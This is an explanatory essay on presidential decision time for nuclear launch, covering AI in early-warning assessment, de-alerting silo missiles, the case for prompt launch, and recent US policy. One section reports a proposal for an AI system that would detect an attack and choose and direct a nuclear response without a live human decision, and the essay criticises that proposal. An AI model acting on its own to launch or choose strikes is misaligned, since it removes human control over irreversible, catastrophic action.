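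The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, comes closer to the launch decision. A volunteer plays the president, learns of incoming missiles, and has about 15 minutes to decide how to respond, using a short list of strike options with estimated deaths. Most volunteers have chosen to launch. But they are not presidents, they know nobody will die, and being given a list of strikes may encourage them to pick one. The results are better evidence about the pressure of the procedure than about AI.

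The AI Frontiers commentary adds that leaders short of time tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and discarded them later. If the first thing a president hears is a finished picture of an attack, there may be no time to reconsider it.

People under pressure can also make mistakes when the computer's data are correct. Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of automation reducing the time people have to decide. But the ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, while some of the crew reported it descending to attack, so it isn't clear that less automation would have saved the airliner.

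### Could AI give the leader more time?

The case for AI is that the present system is slow and also makes mistakes. Strategic Command's commander said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep the technology subordinate to human authority. Hays argues that a well-designed system could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for longer conferences with more people. Long points out that the processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. A model could compare a suspected launch with records of earlier ones and add intelligence about the enemy's readiness. He expects the extra risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in today's system. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could also be used to understand how a crisis might escalate, but insists that the decision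 must stay with people.

The time budget gives a rough upper limit on how much time faster assessment could save. If software cut the crews' three-minute preliminary assessment to seconds, the president would have about 20 minutes instead of 17 in a land-based attack, and about five instead of two in an attack from a nearby submarine. Instant reassessment after radar detected a land-based attack could also save about three minutes, leaving 13 minutes after confirmation instead of ten. But AI cannot help radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon, and it does not help much if the president is asleep and doesn't answer the phone.

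The largest benefit may be stopping false alarms before they reach the president. Software that spots malfunctioning equipment could end an incident like the one in 1980 before anyone calls the White House. But a filter strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms might also remove a real attack, particularly one unlike anything in its training data.

The people running the system mostly determine whether the saved minutes become time to think. They have to keep the deadline unchanged and use the extra time to wait for radar data and bring in advisers, who by Blair's account often failed to join these conferences in time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions. Checking the software's output must also take less time than the software saves, which is more likely if crews can see the original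 sensor data and if at least one confirmation bypasses the model. The Defense Innovation Unit asks bidders for transparent reasoning and a record of data sources, but these would be less useful to a commander with two minutes than to an analyst with an hour.

Under those conditions, AI would probably leave a president better informed than today. Without them, the president could get the same scripted briefing faster and be even less able to question it.

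### What governments have promised

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, collects the main commitments, which the table summarizes.

| Who and when | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
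| US Congress, law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Urges nuclear states to adopt policies keeping command systems that use AI under human control and oversight |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

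Most of these are political statements, and even the American law is a declaration of policy. An early draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI also covered actions that inform nuclear decisions, but the published version left out nuclear weapons altogether.

The word "informing" is the closest these commitments come to addressing the warning picture. An officer who reads out a fused assessment is a human involved in informing the president, even if the officer cannot know what the software discarded. None of the commitments specifies whether crews must be able to see the raw data or whether anyone must tell the president that AI shaped the assessment. They also don't specify whether data from the two sensors must reach people by separate routes, so a government could keep every commitment and still run both sensors' data through one model.

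## Taking missiles off alert or modernizing command: the opposing remedies

Promises of human control do not give a president more time to decide. Critics of launch on warning would do that by taking silo missiles off alert, so that no president has to order a launch before incoming warheads land. Modernizers would keep the option of prompt launch but try to reduce the pressure to use it through better warning, better-prepared advisers and a command system that can survive an attack.

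### Turning off the silo missiles

Every silo that holds a Minuteman III, the current American land-based missile, has a safety switch that maintenance workers turn when they go inside. The switch opens a circuit so that a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first stage, although launch officers several miles away can still monitor the missile. *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) proposes turning the switch in every silo and leaving it that way. Nobody could then launch a missile until a crew travelled to its silo and turned the switch back.

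In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews switched them off within two days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Estimates of how long it would take to put 450 Minuteman IIIs back on alert range from about half a day (Blair's figure) to several days. Much depends on the number of crews. If each visit took two hours including travel, 75 crews could reach all 450 silos in 12 hours, while 25 crews would need a day and a half.

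The switch is quick to reverse and hard to verify, so the Union suggested it as a first step that the United States could take alone while negotiating something stronger. Storing the warheads separately, or putting a heavy barrier over each silo, would take longer to undo and would be easier for other countries to verify.

Turning off the missiles would also guard against a launch that no president had ordered. In October 2010, a badly installed circuit card cut a launch center in Wyoming off from 50 missiles on alert for nearly an hour. Blair worried that the launch centers had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch attempt during that time.

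Removing launch on warning from the war plans is a separate step, and the Union wants both. The table shows why the combination matters.

| Change | Time from order to silo launch | Deadline for saving the silo missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Remove launch on warning from war plans only | Minutes | No plan depends on meeting it, but a president still could |
| Turn off the missiles only | Half a day to several days | Disappears in peacetime, but returns if crews restore alert in a crisis |
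| Both | Half a day to several days | Disappears, and the plans give crews no reason to restore alert |

Missiles taken off alert could not be launched in time to escape an attack, so the 17 minutes estimated earlier for an attack by land-based missiles would no longer limit the president. The president could still order a launch from submarines, which takes up to 15 minutes, but would have no reason to hurry, since an attacker could not find the submarines. General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, wanted leaders to have 24 to 72 hours.

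However, de-alerting does nothing about the deadline created by a threat to the president. If a missile from a nearby submarine is heading for Washington, the president still has about seven minutes to give an order in person, even if the silo missiles are off alert. To address this, Blair proposed ending launch on warning, retiring the silo missiles, relying mainly on submarines, and making survivable command the first priority of modernization.

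*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes Blair's reasoning. Blair thought that both superpowers had neglected command while paying for weapons that could survive a first strike. American planners also had more targets than they could cover after absorbing an attack, which pushed them towards launching first.

### Would a crisis start a race to restore alert?

Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, thinks advocates of de-alerting concentrate on the wrong period. They want to lengthen the time between a warning and impact, which is measured in minutes. In Ford's account, skeptics of de-alerting also care about the days or weeks of a crisis before either side does something that looks like preparation for war. De-alerting might shorten that period.

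As a crisis worsened, each government would worry that war would begin while its missiles were off alert. If one sent crews to its silos, the other would take this as preparation for an attack and send its own. Whichever side finished first would then have a reason to strike while the other was half ready. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning early battles before Russia finished mobilizing. President Obama had promised during his campaign to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, but in 2010 his administration accepted this argument and kept the missiles on alert.

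Verification could make the race worse, because a side that can see the other's silos will notice the first crew going out and may feel it has to respond. A side that cannot see them may suspect cheating and secretly keep some of its own missiles ready. Ford also doubts that 1991 is much of a precedent, because the Minuteman IIs were due for retirement and other missiles stayed on alert.

The Union replies that a race to restore alert can start only if governments believe they need alert missiles in a crisis. If their war plans contain no option to launch on warning, they have no reason to send out the crews. Officers are also most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so that would be the worst time to restore alert.

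This is a good reply for silo missiles. Putting them back on alert mainly restores the ability to launch before the warheads arrive, which the new plans would have given up. It does not hide the missiles or strengthen their silos. But an adversary cannot inspect a war plan, and a frightened president could ignore one. The reply also does not cover bombers, submarines in port or mobile missiles, which become harder to destroy as they disperse. A race to disperse those weapons is already possible, because American bombers have been off alert since 1991, and Chambers and colleagues found that Russia and China kept most of their mobile forces in garrison or port in peacetime.

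Blair admitted that hurried re-alerting could make a crisis much more dangerous. According to Ford, Blair expected governments to raise the readiness of some forces gradually, and thought that these forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would stabilize the crisis. Retiring the silo missiles would at least remove them from any race to re-alert.

Critics of de-alerting also object that it would leave the silos exposed. Missiles that survived an attack would stay off until crews reached them, perhaps through fallout. The Union accepts that the silos are vulnerable but argues that the United States doesn't need them to retaliate. In 2016 the four or five submarines within range of their targets carried about as many warheads as all the silos, and another four or five at sea could move into range within days. An attacker would still have to use warheads on the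 silos, even with their missiles off, to prevent their later use.

### The case for keeping prompt launch

The most careful public defense of the existing option came from a study that Congress ordered in 2018. The House of Representatives wanted to know the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, the law asked more broadly how to give the president more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, conducted the study. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 specialists, including retired heads of Strategic Command, then tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective and that interviewing more former political leaders would have helped. The study is therefore better evidence of what experienced insiders believe than of how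 an adversary would behave.

It identifies three circumstances in which firing promptly could help the United States:

- **After an enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war.** A quick reply might persuade it not to use more. The pressure would be to act within hours or days.
- **When an enemy is about to use more weapons.** A strike could destroy some of them first. The time available might be minutes or hours, and the intelligence would often be ambiguous.
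- **When American forces or command are about to be destroyed.** The president would have only minutes, but the study considers this the least likely of the three.

Only the last depends on launching silo missiles before they are hit. Submarines could carry out many of the other strikes, although silo missiles might be faster in an emergency. The argument for prompt launch is therefore mainly about deterrence. A Russian planner cannot be sure that the silos will still be full when the warheads arrive, or that there will be time to persuade the president to back down. Chambers and colleagues think this uncertainty makes a massive attack less likely, and they advise against giving up the option to launch before impact.

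They also think de-alerting would make crews less skilled, since people who do not have to be ready every day tend to practice less. They would find a joint arrangement with Russia more attractive, but doubt that Moscow would agree to one limited to land-based missiles because it depends so heavily on those missiles.

Their own recommendations would do little to lengthen the worst case. They concede that even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Noticing preparations before a launch could give more time. Cold War analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to spot departures from it, but the study found that this skill had declined. Analysts could misread these signs, but an early alert would lead only to discussions and not to a launch.

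The other proposals would help people use the available minutes better. Officials would prepare a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed adversary, and senior advisers would practice nuclear decisions in regular exercises. Since presidents are hard to schedule, a former elected official could play the president. More reliable communication links would let advisers join the conference from anywhere. The study also recommends keeping open the option of a mobile land-based missile, which would not face the same deadline because it could move away from its known position.

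### An AI that chooses the response

Two American deterrence specialists thought these improvements were too modest. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time, perhaps six minutes, for the existing command system to work. They considered four ways out:

- Build forces that could absorb a first strike, with missiles on roads and railways.
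- Watch for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, and strike first.
- Put missiles close enough to the enemy to leave its leaders equally short of time, in the hope that both sides would then negotiate.
- Build an AI-based system that would carry out the president's response automatically.

Under the AI-based option, the president would approve responses before any crisis. The AI would detect an attack, select one of those responses, and direct the forces to carry it out.

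The American system would go beyond Russia's Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", because it would speed up the response while the president was still alive. Perimeter makes it easier for leaders to wait. Soviet leaders meant to activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it has been improved and still works.

An automated response system would replace a few minutes of decision time with none. A president choosing responses months in advance could not know the circumstances of a particular warning, and nobody would be able to doubt it as Petrov did in 1983. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that an AI can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war that way. An enemy might also try to trigger or mislead the system. The strategist Herman Kahn warned in 1961 that any defense that relied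 on quick reactions could be vulnerable to clever tactics.

The Union's findings on hypersonic speed also weaken the starting assumption. Even where flight times are short, Lowther and McGiffin's own first option, a force that can absorb an attack, would reduce the need to respond quickly without automating the response.

Few modernizers want to go this far. Chambers and colleagues, writing the same summer, proposed better displays for the president but left the choice to the president alone. Strategic Command also wants people to keep authority over AI. Even Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was shrinking decision time, whether or not the country built such a system.

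### Agreement on command, disagreement on launch

The two camps largely agree that command systems should be able to survive an attack. Blair put this first, and Chambers and colleagues made it a main recommendation. Ford believed that stronger command systems and missile defenses could make riding out an attack a credible choice, perhaps for the first time in decades, without changing any missile's alert status. Launch on warning also has critics who do not advocate disarmament. Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official under Reagan, said in 1982 that it left a president too little time for a good decision.

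Survivable command would remove the deadline created by an attack on Washington if the president trusted that a successor could still give orders afterwards. That trust would be hard to earn. Chambers and colleagues point out that many nuclear command links also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would probably attack them early in any war. Ford's missile defenses could also encourage China to put its missiles on alert. The Union reported in 2016 that Chinese officers wanted to do so partly because they feared American defenses.

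If command could survive, the case for keeping prompt launch would then depend on whether it prevents more wars than it might cause. Suppose that each year the option prevents a deliberate attack with probability *d* and causes a mistaken launch with probability *m*. If the resulting wars would be equally bad, and leaving aside any race to restore alert, the option is worth keeping only if *d* is greater than *m*, but nobody has measured either probability.

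Chambers and colleagues think *m* is extremely low, because American officers identified every past false warning before the president had to decide on a launch. The Union considers this weak reassurance and compares nuclear alert with the space shuttle. Before *Challenger* exploded, shuttle managers put the risk of disaster at about one in 100,000 per flight, but two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. In two American false alarms, warning crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts for it, so the good record may be partly due to people who took longer than the procedure allowed.

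The mathematics supports the Union's caution. The United States began putting land-based missiles on alert in 1962. Even if the risk of a mistaken launch had been 1% every year since, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 53%. At the same annual risk, the chance of a mistaken launch over the next 50 years would be about 40%. Sixty-four years without a mistaken launch therefore cannot show that the risk is tolerable, though they don't show that it is as high as 1% either.

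There is also reason to think *d* is small, because submarines already threaten devastating retaliation. Prompt launch therefore matters only for an attacker who would accept that retaliation but not the additional damage from silo missiles. This favors removing launch on warning from the war plans, at least while submarines remain hard to find. If an enemy learned to track them, the silo missiles would matter much more. The case for physically turning off the missiles is less clear, because doing so adds protection against accidents but also some risk of a race.

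### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could reduce some of these risks without settling whether to take missiles off alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use.

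The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants the reviews to cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations and decision support as well as in command systems. Earlier reviewers could generally assume that a system would behave as its designers intended, that testing would reveal its faults, and that human judgment would remain central. Reviewers of systems that use AI would have to check those assumptions. The organization does not consider keeping a human in the loop sufficient protection.

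Reviewers could, for example, trace the satellite and radar data to see whether both pass through the same model before anyone compares them. They could also feed false warnings into an exercise and time how long crews take to find the error. Neither camp has much reason to object to such a review. But a review by itself would not give leaders more time to decide, and much of its value would depend on whether officials acted on findings they would probably keep secret.

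### American policy in 2025 and 2026

American law now bars the Pentagon from reducing the land-based missile fleet below 400 or lowering its alert status, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Deterrence Legislative Summary* of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that every annual defense act since fiscal 2017 had included the minimum of 400, but the new act writes it into the permanent US Code. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expects this to make the minimum harder to repeal. In 2015 the Union wrote that a presidential order would be enough to turn off the missiles. A president who tried this now would probably have to get Congress to change the law or challenge Congress's authority over alert levels.

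The government also plans to keep missiles in silos for decades. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, should begin to enter service in the early 2030s (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). Fetter (2026), in *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, reports that Sentinel's estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025, and argues that extending the life of Minuteman III through the 2030s would have cost much less. The Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). New silos would still be fixed targets, so they would not remove the pressure to launch before an attack arrives.

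Modernizers in Congress have the alert policy they wanted, and the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act also authorizes full funding for renewing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Union of Concerned Scientists made its detailed case for de-alerting in 2015 and 2016, when it hoped American restraint would discourage China from adopting launch on warning. The Pentagon now believes China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning.

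The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would give more weight to limited nuclear strikes in regional wars and may give less to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The second change would weaken one of the three reasons Chambers and colleagues gave for being able to fire promptly, but the law would still require the silo missiles to stay on alert.
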